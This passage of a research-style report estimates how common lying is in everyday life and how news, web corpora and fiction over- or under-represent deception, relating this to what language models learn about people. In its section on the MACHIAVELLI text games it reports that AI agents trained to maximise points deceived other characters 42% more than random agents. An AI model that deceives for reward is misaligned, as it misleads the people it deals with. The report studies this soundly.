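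Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Correcting for it lowered their estimate for coin flips. They also found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies.

The liar rate of 30 to 52% in experiments and the 7% of communication that is lies in diaries can both be true of the same people. The experiments only count occasions when people can gain by lying, and in most conversations there is little to gain. Timothy Levine told UAB News that people mostly don't lie unless they have a reason to. As a hypothetical example, if people had a good reason to lie in one conversation in seven, and did so half the time, they would lie in about 7% of their conversations.

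Some everyday situations, such as job interviews, are closer to the experiments, because people have a lot to gain by lying and the listener often can't check. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that candidates tell outright lies in 28 to 75% of job interviews. Usually, though, liars in everyday life have some chance of being caught, and they may hurt a friend rather than cost an experimenter money. Shalvi and colleagues consider this a major gap in the research, since most experiments involve people who act alone and whose lies nobody can detect.

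### Lost wallets and dropped papers

Lost-wallet experiments measure a mixture of honesty and helpfulness, because returning a wallet takes effort and someone who leaves it in a drawer may be lazy rather than dishonest. Someone can also keep a wallet without telling a lie. But these experiments observe people in ordinary life, and the people usually don't know they are being studied.

In the largest of these experiments, Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 wallets at institutions in 40 countries. *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), reports that people returned 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. If greed were the main reason for keeping a wallet, adding money should have made people less likely to return it. Many people who didn't return a wallet without money probably thought it wasn't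 worth the trouble.

People greatly underestimate how often lost wallets are returned. In a survey, residents of Toronto put the chance of getting a lost wallet back from a stranger at 23%, but when researchers dropped wallets there, more than 80% came back. Of 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities, two-thirds came back, about double what Americans expected. In the 40-country experiment, the return rate was 1.8 times what people expected. This last comparison is rougher because the survey asked about a wallet found by a stranger, while the wallets in the experiment went to people at institutions, which may have had procedures for lost property.

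However, people are fairly good at judging which countries are more honest. Expected and actual return rates had a correlation of 0.62 across the 40 countries, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and both rates were highest in the Nordic countries. Still, people underestimate how honest strangers are in general, and this pessimism could also affect what they write. For example, a blogger who advises readers to give up on a lost wallet makes strangers sound dishonest without reporting a theft.

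People do small favours less often than the wallet results might suggest. In 24 US cities, researchers gave strangers a chance to help, for example by picking up papers someone had dropped. Strangers helped 53% of the time in 1994 and 49% in 2005, and less often in larger, denser and poorer cities. Between 2001 and 2011, people in the United States became about 10% less likely to post a lost letter they found, but Canadians did not. But Americans became more cooperative in experiments between 1956 and 2017, according to Helliwell and colleagues.

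These figures are a baseline for helpfulness, not honesty, and some passers-by may not even have noticed the papers.

### What these studies could miss

Diary participants may under-report their lies, but the under-reporting would have to be extreme to change the overall picture. If participants in the 91-day study reported only half of their lies, the true share of dishonest communication would be 14%. For the share to reach half, they would have had to hide six of every seven lies. Bushwick reports that the frequent liars in the Amsterdam survey were open about their habit. The die-roll experiments, which don't depend on people admitting to lies, also suggest that many people stay honest when lying would pay.

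The estimate for big lies is less reliable. Even in an anonymous diary, someone may record a white lie about a friend's haircut but leave out a lie about an affair. If people reported every white lie but only a third of their big lies, big lies would make up about 2.4% of communication instead of 0.8%. Participants also decided for themselves which lies were white, and the people they lied to might have classified some of them differently.

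A second objection is that diaries miss fraud by companies and governments. They do catch a little. One participant in DePaulo and colleagues' study lied about a cost per square foot "to make money for the company", which the researchers classified as a lie told for someone else's benefit. But people who plan large frauds are unlikely to turn up in a sample of 70, and a diary would count a false statement to a million investors as one lie. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed US firms commit securities fraud in a given year, but a share of firms can't be added to a share of conversations. For governments, it is hard to say what the total should even be.

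The samples are also narrow. Students took part in about 77% of the experiments that Gerlach and colleagues analysed, and most took place in the United States, Germany and other rich Western countries. Honesty varies between countries. Shalvi and colleagues describe a study of 2,568 people in which participants from societies with more rule-breaking reported higher die rolls, often apparently by choosing the best of several rolls. Western samples may be a reasonable baseline for text by Western writers, but they are a weaker one for a corpus in dozens of languages.

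### Different definitions, different rates

The highest rates come from asking whether people have *ever* lied. In *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, Le and Chopik report that at least 90% of patients say they have been dishonest with a health practitioner at some point, but they also describe patients as more honest than not. Both can be true because a patient who has a 10% chance of lying at each appointment has about a 90% chance of having lied at least once after 22 appointments.

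The table shows how much the rate depends on what researchers count. The figure for big lies is calculated from the two percentages in the 91-day study.

| What is counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| People who told at least one lie in a week | 91–99% | DePaulo and colleagues |
| Patients who have ever been dishonest with a practitioner | 90% or more | Le and Chopik |
| US adults who reported a lie in the past 24 hours | 40% | Serota and colleagues |
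| Lies per 100 social interactions, mostly of ten minutes or more | 20–31 | DePaulo and colleagues |
| Lies as a share of all communication | 7% | UW-La Crosse |
| Big lies as a share of all communication | about 0.8% | UW-La Crosse |
| People who lied in experiments when it paid | 30–52% | Gerlach and colleagues |
| Wallets that people did not return | 49–60% | Helliwell and colleagues |

If a count of lies in a novel's conversations includes every brief exchange, the 7% is the better baseline. If the count leaves out honest conversations shorter than ten minutes, the students' 31 lies per 100 interactions is better. The 0.8% is the closest match for a count of serious betrayals, but under-reporting is more likely to distort it than the other figures.

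## Deception and wrongdoing in news and on the web

News coverage greatly overrepresents some kinds of wrongdoing, but the best measurements are of killing rather than deception. Almost every death in the United States has an official cause, so researchers can compare causes of death with newspaper coverage of them. In the New York Times in 2023, homicide's share of the coverage was about 43 times its share of deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). For terrorism, the ratio was over 18,000.

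### Murder, terrorism and heart disease

Our World in Data, a research website linked to the University of Oxford, compared deaths from 15 causes with news coverage of those causes, which accounted for about 76% of US deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in this group but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website showed a similar pattern, despite their different politics.

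Acisu (2025), one of the researchers, describes the method in a companion document with the same title. The team searched the three outlets for articles that used words related to each cause more than once. Counting single mentions would have included many obituaries, which often name a cause of death without discussing it. The team repeated the searches on more than 200 US news sources and got similar results, with slightly less coverage of terrorism.

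The formula for selective reporting gives a rough measure of this bias. If homicide caused 1% of these deaths (the true share was slightly lower), a ratio of 43 means it received 43% of the coverage. The odds rise from 1 to 99 in life to 43 to 57 in the newspaper, so a homicide received about 75 times as much coverage as the average death from another cause. This is far above the factor of 5 used in the earlier example about lying.

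The ratio for terrorism is much less reliable than the one for homicide. Terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States in 2023, and a ratio of 18,000 means it received roughly 12% of the coverage. If it had killed 160 people and newspapers had published the same articles, the ratio would have been about 1,800. An earlier analysis by a student, Owen Shen, found ratios of about 31 for homicide and about 3,900 for terrorism (Nieman Lab, 2019). The two analyses are fairly close on homicide but differ by a factor of almost five on terrorism.

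The searches also counted articles about terrorism anywhere in the world, but the 16 deaths were all in the United States. "Hostage" was one of the search terms, and Hamas took hostages in its attack on Israel in October 2023, so much of the coverage was presumably about deaths that the comparison left out. The search for homicide had a similar but smaller problem, since its terms included "assault" and "domestic violence", which are often not fatal. Acisu adds that some articles had several web addresses and were counted more than once. Correcting these problems would change the figure of 43, but probably wouldn't bring it close to 1.

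More importantly, these figures are shares only of the coverage of 15 causes of death. Most newspaper articles aren't about death, so murder appears in far fewer than 43% of all articles.

### From murder to fraud

The same selection probably affects fraud, since an honest sale is as routine as a death from heart disease. But the ratio may well differ. A murder usually leaves a body, whereas Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered. Accounting fraud is also harder to explain in a short article than a shooting. The comparison is harder to make for fraud than for deaths, because nobody keeps a register of honest sales.

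Comparisons between types of crime suggest that news favours violence over deception. *Americans’ Experiences With Local Crime News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2024) is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,146 US adults. About 37% said they saw news about local property crime at least weekly, compared with 32% for violent crime, although violent crime is far less common than property crime. Only 11% said they saw news that often about white-collar crime, such as corporate fraud or political corruption. These figures show what people remember seeing, which may differ from what news outlets published.

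Counts of articles show the same pattern. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, studied six US daily newspapers from the places with the most and least crime per person. They found that the stories focused on violent crime and that non-violent crimes were "greatly underreported". There is less evidence about financial crime. Sullivan and Chermak (2012) noted that little research existed on news coverage of it when they studied the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Newspapers also differ, and one that follows a long corruption inquiry could easily publish more about fraud than about burglary.

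However, news can underreport fraud compared with other crimes and still overreport it compared with honest business. Suppose a town has 10,000 business deals in a year, of which 10 are fraudulent, and also has 10 assaults. The local paper reports eight of the assaults and two of the frauds, and mentions 20 honest deals, mostly shop openings and house sales. Fraud makes up half of these crimes in the town but only a fifth of those in the paper. Yet it makes up 0.1% of the town's deals and about 9% of those in the paper, so the overrepresentation ratio is about 90. Studies that compare crimes only with each other can't detect this, because they leave out the honest deals.

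Government censorship can also bias news in the opposite direction. In *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, Casolino (2020) searched about 42 million articles from the New York Times and three Italian newspapers for words such as "killed" and "suicide". Casolino estimates that about three-quarters of domestic deaths and suicides went unreported while the Italian press was censored during the First World War and the Fascist regime. A government that hides deaths can presumably hide corruption too, so text from countries without a free press might describe officials as more honest than they are.

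### Why news selects wrongdoing

News organisations favour new events. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so, as Our World in Data points out, a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. Each murder makes a different headline, and a journalist can name the victim and tell their story. Crimes also do harm, so readers have a practical reason to want to know about them. Our World in Data also holds readers partly responsible, because they click on dramatic stories and so encourage news organisations to publish more of them.

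There is good experimental evidence that readers prefer negative headlines. Upworthy, a website known for click-bait, used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

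Such a small effect could still matter if editors always published the winning headline. But each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so it tested how to word a story, not which story to cover. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which can describe a film or a disease as well as a fraud. So the study supports the idea that readers' preferences make news more negative, but it doesn't show that readers prefer news about deception.

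*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) used 43,932 headlines from the same archive. Negative language and language about group identity both attracted readers, and the two effects added up. If this holds elsewhere, an accusation that the other side's politicians lied should attract readers, because it is negative and appeals to group loyalty.

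Each reported event then appears in many texts. A single shop theft can lead to an article about the crime, another about the arrest, several about the trial, an opinion column and a few hundred comments. Few of these texts are copies of one another, so most would stay in a training corpus after developers removed duplicates.

Human readers may not correct for all this. Eddy and colleagues found that 33% of people who often get local crime news were very or extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never do. But people who already worry about crime may follow crime news more closely, as the survey report acknowledges, and some of them may live in places with more crime.

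### How much of the web is news

News articles make up only about 9% of the text in a typical web corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A large language model labeled the topic and format of about 100,000 pages, and much smaller models trained on those labels classified the rest.

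The table gives the shares for the categories most relevant to deception, first in the whole corpus and then in the pages that two common quality filters would keep. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that look educational, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. Each page has both a format and a topic, so a newspaper report of a robbery counts once in each half of the table.

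| Category | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Format** | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
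| Organisations' own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| **Topic** | | | |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The share of the corpus classified as crime and law, only 3.1%, is a poor measure of how much wrongdoing the corpus describes. Wettig and colleagues put financial crime under finance, a bribery scandal could easily end up under politics, and a blog post about an unfaithful husband would probably come under social life. But the crime and law category presumably also includes solicitors' websites and explanations of how to write a will, which mostly describe honest people.

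Both filters reduce the share of news, and DCLM-fasttext more than halves it, although neither was designed with honesty in mind. DCLM-fasttext also nearly triples the share of creative writing, making it larger than the share of news. A developer who chooses a filter because it improves test scores may therefore also raise or lower the share of training text about deception. For example, FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style articles, which include biographies of fraudsters but also articles on topics unrelated to deception.

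These figures describe one web corpus, and developers often add other sources, such as books and computer code. The leading companies may use quite different mixtures.

### Web text that is itself deceptive

The table also gives a rough idea of how much web text people wrote to deceive. User reviews make up 1.9% of the corpus. If 8% of that text were fake, the same share as among reviews submitted to Tripadvisor in 2024, fake reviews would make up about 0.15% of the corpus. The figure would be lower if moderators blocked some fakes before publication, and higher if other websites screened reviews less carefully.

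Spam and ads make up another 2.2%, but much of this isn't deception in the usual sense. Ads can be truthful, and the category also includes pages with no apparent purpose and pages stuffed with keywords to attract search engines. Keyword stuffing may mislead a search engine, but a person who opens the page can see at once that it is useless.

The amount of false news is harder to estimate from these categories, because a classifier that only identifies formats would label a convincing fabricated article as news. If, hypothetically, 5% of the news in the corpus were fabricated, fabricated news would make up 0.45% of all the text.

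Ordinary sales copy could contribute more deception than any of these. Product pages make up 11.5% of the corpus, and their writers have a reason to exaggerate. If a tenth of that text were written to mislead, it would make up 1.15% of the corpus, more than the fake reviews and fabricated news together. Exaggeration that nobody takes literally, such as "the best coffee in town", is hardly lying, but a seller who writes "clinically proven" knowing that no trial took place is lying.

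Even with all the spam included, these guesses add up to about 4% of the corpus. In the 91-day diary study, 7% of everyday communication was lies and 0.8% was big lies. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a share of text and the others are shares of conversations and messages, but it suggests that the web could contain fewer lies than everyday talk but more lies told for money. Quality filters would then remove a good part of them, since both filters reduce the shares of spam, reviews and product pages.

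### Positive words and bad news

Studies of vocabulary provide the best evidence that text is not mostly bleak. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) examined the most common words in 24 collections of text in 10 languages, about 10,000 words per language. The collections included books, news, social media, web pages, film and television subtitles, and song lyrics. Each word received 50 ratings from native speakers on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 5 as neutral. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5.

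The lean towards positive words was about equally strong among common and rarer words, so it wasn't the result of a few cheerful words that people use all the time. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) later found a similar lean towards safe words over dangerous ones in English fiction, Wikipedia, talk radio, Twitter and the New York Times. They used ratings of about 20,000 English words and phrases and took account of how often people use each one. Robertson and colleagues report that even on Upworthy, where negative words attracted more clicks, positive words were slightly more common in headlines, at 2.83% of all words compared with 2.62% for negative words.

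The New York Times writes far more about homicide than homicide's share of deaths would justify, yet it mostly uses safe words. The word study used articles from 1987 to 2007, not 2023, but the newspaper is unlikely to have changed that much. The mismatch arises mainly because most of the words in a report about a crime aren't about the crime. A story about a murder also mentions the victim's family, the street and the weather. Dodds and colleagues also found that the Sherlock Holmes stories lean towards safe words, even though they are full of murderers and impostors. Some of the safe words are also very bland. The largest cluster on their chart for the New York Times came from the word "be", which raters had placed well on the safe side.

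Passages involving deception can also contain more positive words than passages involving honesty. "My trusted friend promised us a safe and happy retirement" has hardly any negative words, yet it could begin a report of an investment fraud. A phishing email may congratulate its victim on winning a prize. Counting positive words would make both texts look like good news.

People also tend to use positive words when they write about bad experiences. In *My Sadness*, healthy participants wrote about good and bad events in their own lives. They used more positive emotional words about the bad events than negative ones about the good events. The researchers suggest that participants were trying to see the bad events in a better light. Someone writing about a betrayal may likewise end by thanking the friends who helped.

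The lean towards positive words is strong evidence that text isn't mostly grim, and it held in every language and type of text in the 2014 study. A model that learned the general tone of human life from text would probably learn a fairly cheerful one. But Dodds and colleagues didn't compare the words with how pleasant life is, so their study can't show whether text is more positive or more negative than life. In the smartphone study of everyday morality, people reported about three moral acts of their own for every immoral one. If life is mostly good, text could be mostly positive and still make life look worse than it is.

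### Counting deceptive acts

A direct test would count the deceptive and honest acts that a corpus describes. Existing labels don't do this. Wettig and colleagues have no category for deception, and neither does *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which classifies each document in a 24-trillion-token corpus from the company Essential AI by topic, format, complexity and quality. These labels would still make the count easier. A researcher could draw a few hundred passages from each format, have people or a language model mark every statement or exchange as honest or deceptive, and weight the results by each format's share of the corpus.

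Such a count would matter most for text other than news, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30% of the exchanges described in news articles involve deception, compared with 3% in all other text, and that both kinds of text describe exchanges equally often. News makes up 9% of the corpus, so the overall share would be 0.09 × 30% + 0.91 × 3%, or about 5.4%. If the figure for news were 20% or 40% instead, the overall share would be 4.5% or 6.3%. If the figure for other text were 1% or 6%, it would be 3.6% or 8.2%.

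The overall share therefore depends more on ordinary web pages than on the news, even though most of the research is about news. Personal blogs, comment sections and forums make up 31% of the corpus and often describe how people treat each other. Bloggers may write about a cheating boyfriend more readily than a faithful one, but they may also write about events that involved no deception, such as a holiday.

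## Deception and wrongdoing in fiction

Stories probably contain more lies per conversation than life does, but the best counts come from American sitcoms and text-based games, not from novels. These counts are also in different units, so they give only a rough idea of how much fiction exaggerates deception.

### Why plots need secrets

Suppose a man in a novel tells his business partner that he has repaid their loan, when he has gambled the money away. Readers who know this may feel nervous every time the partner opens the post, while readers who don't will be surprised when the bank calls. *Creating Suspenseful Stories* (2024) attributes these effects to differences in what readers and characters know. Readers can feel suspense when they know something the characters don't, especially if it makes a bad outcome for the protagonist more likely. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) similarly describes tension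 as the result of unequal information and a delayed resolution. A lie provides both, because one character knows more than another and the truth could come out at any time.

However, unequal information doesn't require a lie. The audience can notice a shark before the swimmers do without anyone having deceived the swimmers. So the need for suspense explains the number of secrets in stories better than the number of liars.

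Detective stories depend more directly on deception. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) models them with two imaginary readers, a gullible one who follows the false trails and a brilliant one who understands the clues. In a successful mystery, the two readers' predictions stay different, so the solution can be surprising and still make sense. This gets harder as the story gets longer, because either each clue must reveal very little or the writer needs more misdirection. A murderer's false alibi helps because it can mislead both the detective and the gullible reader. A romance or a picture book about a lost dog can work without deception, so the rate of lying probably varies a lot between genres.

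### Lies in sitcoms

In *Lying in Familial Relationships as Portrayed in Domestic Sitcoms Since the Recession*, Bressler (2014) recorded 589 lies in 84 episodes of Disney-owned family sitcoms, or seven per episode. The average member of the community group in DePaulo and colleagues' diary study told that many in a week.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because an episode follows several characters and skips the hours in which nothing happens. The share of conversations that contain a lie would be a fairer measure, but calculating it requires guessing how many conversations an episode has. If there are between 20 and 60, and each lie occurs in a different one, then 12 to 35% of them contain a lie. In the 91-day diary study, lies made up 7% of communication. Lying would then be overrepresented by a factor of about 1.7 to 5.

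Even this range applies only to family comedies, whose plots often depend on a character hiding something from a parent or spouse. The characters' motives may be fairly realistic, though. *Lying in prime time* (1992) found that sitcom characters lie mainly out of self-interest, which was also the more common motive in the diary research by DePaulo and colleagues.

### Violence and kindness on television

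The best-known counts of wrongdoing in fiction are of violence. *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) analysed 1,674 programmes of American network drama from 1967 to 1979, usually all those shown in one week each autumn. Two pairs of trained coders watched each programme independently. They recorded physical force that hurt or killed someone, or credibly threatened to, but not insults or idle threats. They counted slapstick, and also accidents and natural disasters, since in fiction a writer chooses to make these happen.

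Gerbner and colleagues combined their results into an index:

violence index = % of programmes with any violence + 2 × violent episodes per programme + 2 × violent episodes per hour + % of characters involved in violence + % of characters involved in killing.

The index averaged 178 over the 13 years. It can be used to compare years or channels, but not to compare television with real life, which has no equivalent of a programme. The number of violent episodes per hour is better for that comparison. Gerbner and colleagues give typical values of about 4 to 9 for the two rates in the index. Hardly anyone sees four violent incidents in an ordinary hour, so television drama clearly overrepresented violence, even allowing for the accidents.

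Children's fiction was at least as violent. In 1979 the index was 210 for weekend daytime programmes, which were mostly for children, compared with 174 overall. More recent films show a similar pattern. According to Live Science's *Sorry, Mufasa*, researchers found that two-thirds of animated films showed a death, compared with half of the top-grossing adult dramas of the same years. Characters in the animated films were also 2.8 times as likely to be murdered.

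Television may exaggerate kindness too. *Altruism on American television* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2006) studied 2,227 programmes of all genres on 18 channels and found helping or sharing in 73% of them, at a rate of 2.92 incidents per hour. The study's definition of altruism excluded simple sociability and the duties of a job or family, so a nurse treating a patient wouldn't count. At this rate, a person awake for 16 hours would see about 47 such acts a day, which is probably more than most people see.

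Drama leaves out most of the time people spend sleeping, commuting and watching television, so almost anything eventful happens more often per hour than in life. The balance between good and bad acts is therefore a better measure of how fiction portrays people than either rate alone. Gerbner and colleagues' figures for violence and Smith and colleagues' figures for helping suggest that television shows somewhat more violence than helping, whereas people in the smartphone study of everyday morality reported doing far more moral acts than immoral ones. But the two television studies are decades apart, and only one was limited to drama. Comparing fiction with the experiments on helping strangers would also require counting the times a character could have helped and didn't.

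### Deception in text adventures

The most detailed labels for deception come from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023 to test whether AI agents behave unethically when doing so earns them points. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes. In a typical scene, the player reads a short passage and chooses one of several actions.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions behind the labels. The question for deception is whether the player lies, misleads or deceives others, and the examples include white lies, lying by omission, impersonation and fraud. This definition is about as broad as the one in the diary studies. Other questions cover acts such as killing, stealing and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the reference labels as the combined judgement of a set of experts. When they trained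 programs to predict the labels, they left out cases where crowdworkers had disagreed.

They don't report what share of actions is deceptive, but their program's test scores imply one. Let p be that share. The program detected 85.3% of the deceptive actions and misjudged 9.4% of all actions. Its F1 score was 0.435. This score is twice the share of actions correctly identified as deceptive, divided by the same quantity plus the share of errors:

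0.435 = (2 × 0.853p) / (2 × 0.853p + 0.094).

Solving for p gives about 4.2%. The same calculation for the other labels gives the following estimates.

| Label | Share of available actions |
|---|---:|
| Deception | 4.2% |
| Physical harm, including killing | 4.0% |
| Non-physical harm | 2.1% |
| Planning or wishing harm | 1.6% |
| Manipulation, such as blackmail | 1.1% |
| Killing | 1.0% |
| Spying | 0.7% |
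| Unfair treatment | 0.7% |
| Stealing | 0.6% |
| Trespassing | 0.5% |

The estimates could be off by a factor of two. Mujtaba and colleagues mention nearly 100 examples each of killing and trespassing among almost 20,000 others, or about 0.5% each. That matches the estimate for trespassing but is half the estimate for killing.

The 4.2% rate and the 7% in the diary study measure different things. Many actions in a game, such as opening a door, involve no communication. The labels also cover only the player's conduct, so a game in which other characters lie constantly could score zero. And the player takes only one of the actions on offer. If every scene had four options, 4.2% would be consistent with one scene in six offering the player a chance to lie.

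Games built on choices aren't typical fiction either. Their writers have to give the player real alternatives, and a dishonest option is an obvious one, whereas a novelist only has to write what the character does. The games that Mujtaba and colleagues selected for their main experiments include *Undercover Agent* and *Trials of the Thief-Taker*, where some deception is to be expected.

### What readers learn about a lie

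Bressler could count 589 lies because a sitcom's audience usually knows when a character is lying. Fake hotel reviews are much harder to count.

A successful lie in a real email may leave behind only an email that looks honest. A novelist who writes "'I've never been here before,' he lied" tells the reader that the statement is false and that the speaker knows it. The novelist may later explain what the character was hiding and how his wife found out. Fiction can therefore include a lot of information that successful lies in real life don't leave behind, such as the truth, the liar's motive and the effect on the victim. Court reports can include this too, but only for lies that somebody discovered.

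The information sometimes arrives late or not at all. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, readers learn only at the end that the narrator is the murderer. Henry James never settles whether the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* is a reliable witness. A passage from the middle of a detective story may also include a false alibi but not the later scene that exposes it. But these are exceptions to a strong convention, which is largely why readers discuss them.

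Stories often judge the liar too. In *What are the most common moral lessons within movies?*, Follows analysed almost 6,000 films from the past decade and concluded that even those without an explicit message usually support some view of right and wrong. In Disney films, villains are more likely to violate care and fairness in pursuit of power, while heroes are more likely to risk their own safety for values such as care and loyalty, according to *What can heroes and villains teach young audiences?* (2025). The University at Buffalo's *Study finds values of Disney’s heroes and villains stable across eight decades* (2023) reports that these values have changed little in eight decades. Someone who learned about people from these films might expect dishonesty from villains but not from people in general.

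But in many stories the deceiver wins or the audience is on the deceiver's side. Folktales around the world have tricksters who cheat others and get away with it, and people who watch a heist film usually want the thieves to fool the bank. Bressler found that sitcom characters who lied to outsiders for financial gain were generally rewarded, while those who lied to start or maintain a relationship were punished. Most people would probably judge those lies the other way round. Tamborini, Hahn and colleagues found in *The Representation of Altruistic and Egoistic Motivations in Children's TV Programming* that children's television stressed egoistic motives, though these included a desire for competence and autonomy, which needn't hurt anyone.

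The MACHIAVELLI games are a rough test of whether deception helps players score points. Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents to maximize points in ten of the games, and these agents deceived others 42% more than an agent that chose at random. The results varied enormously between games, and more successful players may also have more chances to lie because they get further. When training included a penalty for harmful actions, the agents deceived about as often as the random one but still earned 93% as many points as without the penalty. So most of the extra deception was probably unnecessary, even in games that sometimes rewarded it.

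In most of these cases, the audience still knows that the trickster or thief is lying. Fiction therefore reveals deception much more reliably than it presents it as wrong.

People may draw conclusions about real life even from stories they know are invented. Gerbner and colleagues argued that drama teaches viewers how the world works, and found that white Americans who watched more television were more mistrustful. Among non-white Americans, who were more mistrustful as a group, those who watched more were *less* mistrustful. The researchers took this to mean that television draws different groups towards a common outlook. But mistrustful people may choose to stay at home and watch more television, so these comparisons are weak evidence that the programmes changed anyone's mind.

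### How much training text is fiction

Fiction seems to be a small part of a typical web corpus. Creative writing made up 1.9% of the text that Wettig and colleagues classified, and 5.4% after the DCLM-fasttext quality filter. That category only approximates fiction, since it presumably includes poems and probably excludes plot summaries on fan sites. Earlier training sets often combined sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a collection of books, but Wettig and colleagues say that the best models now rely overwhelmingly on text from web crawls. A company that adds a large library of novels could still train on a much higher share of fiction.

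*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, on features such as conflict and how far readers see events from a character's point of view. Both scores were high for Reddit and for books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and low for Wikipedia. Pages about crime and law had plenty of conflict but rarely a character's point of view, so they may describe wrongdoing but little of what the wrongdoer was thinking.

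Johnson and colleagues chose extra narrative passages for their sample, so it can't show what share of Dolma consists of stories. Even so, most conflict scores were close to the minimum. Their definition of conflict also includes a struggle with oneself or with the weather, so conflict that involves deception must be rarer still.

Creative writing could contain a larger share of the corpus's lies than of its words. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the exchanges in creative writing involve deception, compared with 3% elsewhere. If creative writing makes up 1.9% of the corpus and has as many exchanges per page as other text, the overall rate is about 3.5%. But fiction is full of dialogue, while product pages have hardly any. If creative writing has five times as many exchanges per page, the overall rate rises to 5.4%. Under the same assumption, the rate reaches 9% with the share of creative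 writing that remains after DCLM-fasttext filtering.

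## What language models come to expect of people

Most tests find that chatbots take a fairly kind view of people, sometimes kinder than people's view of each other. But nearly all of the tests used models that had been through post-training, so the results show less clearly what the models learned from text.

### A different rate for each context

A model can learn a different rate of deception for each kind of document. Suppose that 10% of documents are crime stories, in which 60% of the acts described are deceptive, and the other 90% are ordinary text, in which 3% are. If every document describes the same number of acts, the overall rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 3%, or 8.7%. But a model that can distinguish the two kinds should predict 60% in crime stories and 3% in ordinary text.

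Under the penalty from the cashier example (with natural logarithms), a model that always predicts 8.7% has an average penalty of about 0.30 per act, compared with about 0.19 for one that adjusts its prediction to the kind of document. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) describes such models as capturing both the observable text and its hidden structure. The kind of document is a simple example of that structure.

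If the model always identifies the kind of text it is processing, adding crime stories to the corpus doesn't distort its predictions about ordinary people. Doubling the share of crime stories to 20% raises the overall rate to 14.4%, but the right prediction for ordinary text is still 3%.

This protection weakens when the context is ambiguous. "A man asked a stranger to watch his suitcase" could come from a thriller or a travel blog. If the sentence is five times as likely to appear in a crime story as in ordinary text, and crime stories make up 10% of the corpus, there is a 36% chance that it comes from one, and the model should predict deception about 23% of the time. If crime stories make up 20% of the corpus, those figures rise to 56% and about 35%. So the mix of documents matters most when the model has little other context, as when a user describes a colleague in one sentence and asks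 what he is up to.

Recognising the context also can't correct for everyday events that nobody writes down. In the example, the rate of deception in ordinary text is 3%. If bloggers leave out most of their uneventful dealings with people, the rate in ordinary life might be only 1%. A model that identifies blogs perfectly would then still predict three times the real rate when asked about everyday life. To do better, it would have to learn how bloggers choose what to write about.

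Models can fill some of these gaps by combining what they learn from different examples. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that learn from images and captions, notes that captions may mention "green bananas" more often than "yellow bananas", but a model can still learn what a yellow banana looks like because yellow looks much the same on other objects. The meaning of "before" is harder to learn, because the moments before a game and before an exam look nothing alike and only about 0.2% of the captions help. Everyday honesty could be like either case. Its examples vary, as those of "before" do, since giving the right change has little in common with admitting a mistake at work, but text contains many examples of people telling each other true things.

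*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that early language models were better than raw word counts at judging how plausible common but rarely mentioned actions and outcomes were. But the models overestimated very rare ones, amplifying the bias in their training text. If the same were true of deception, a model might estimate reasonably well how often cashiers give the right change but expect far too many elaborate frauds. The study covered events in general, and its models were tiny by current standards, but they were pretrained models without the assistant training that complicates most later results.

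### Predicting what people do with money

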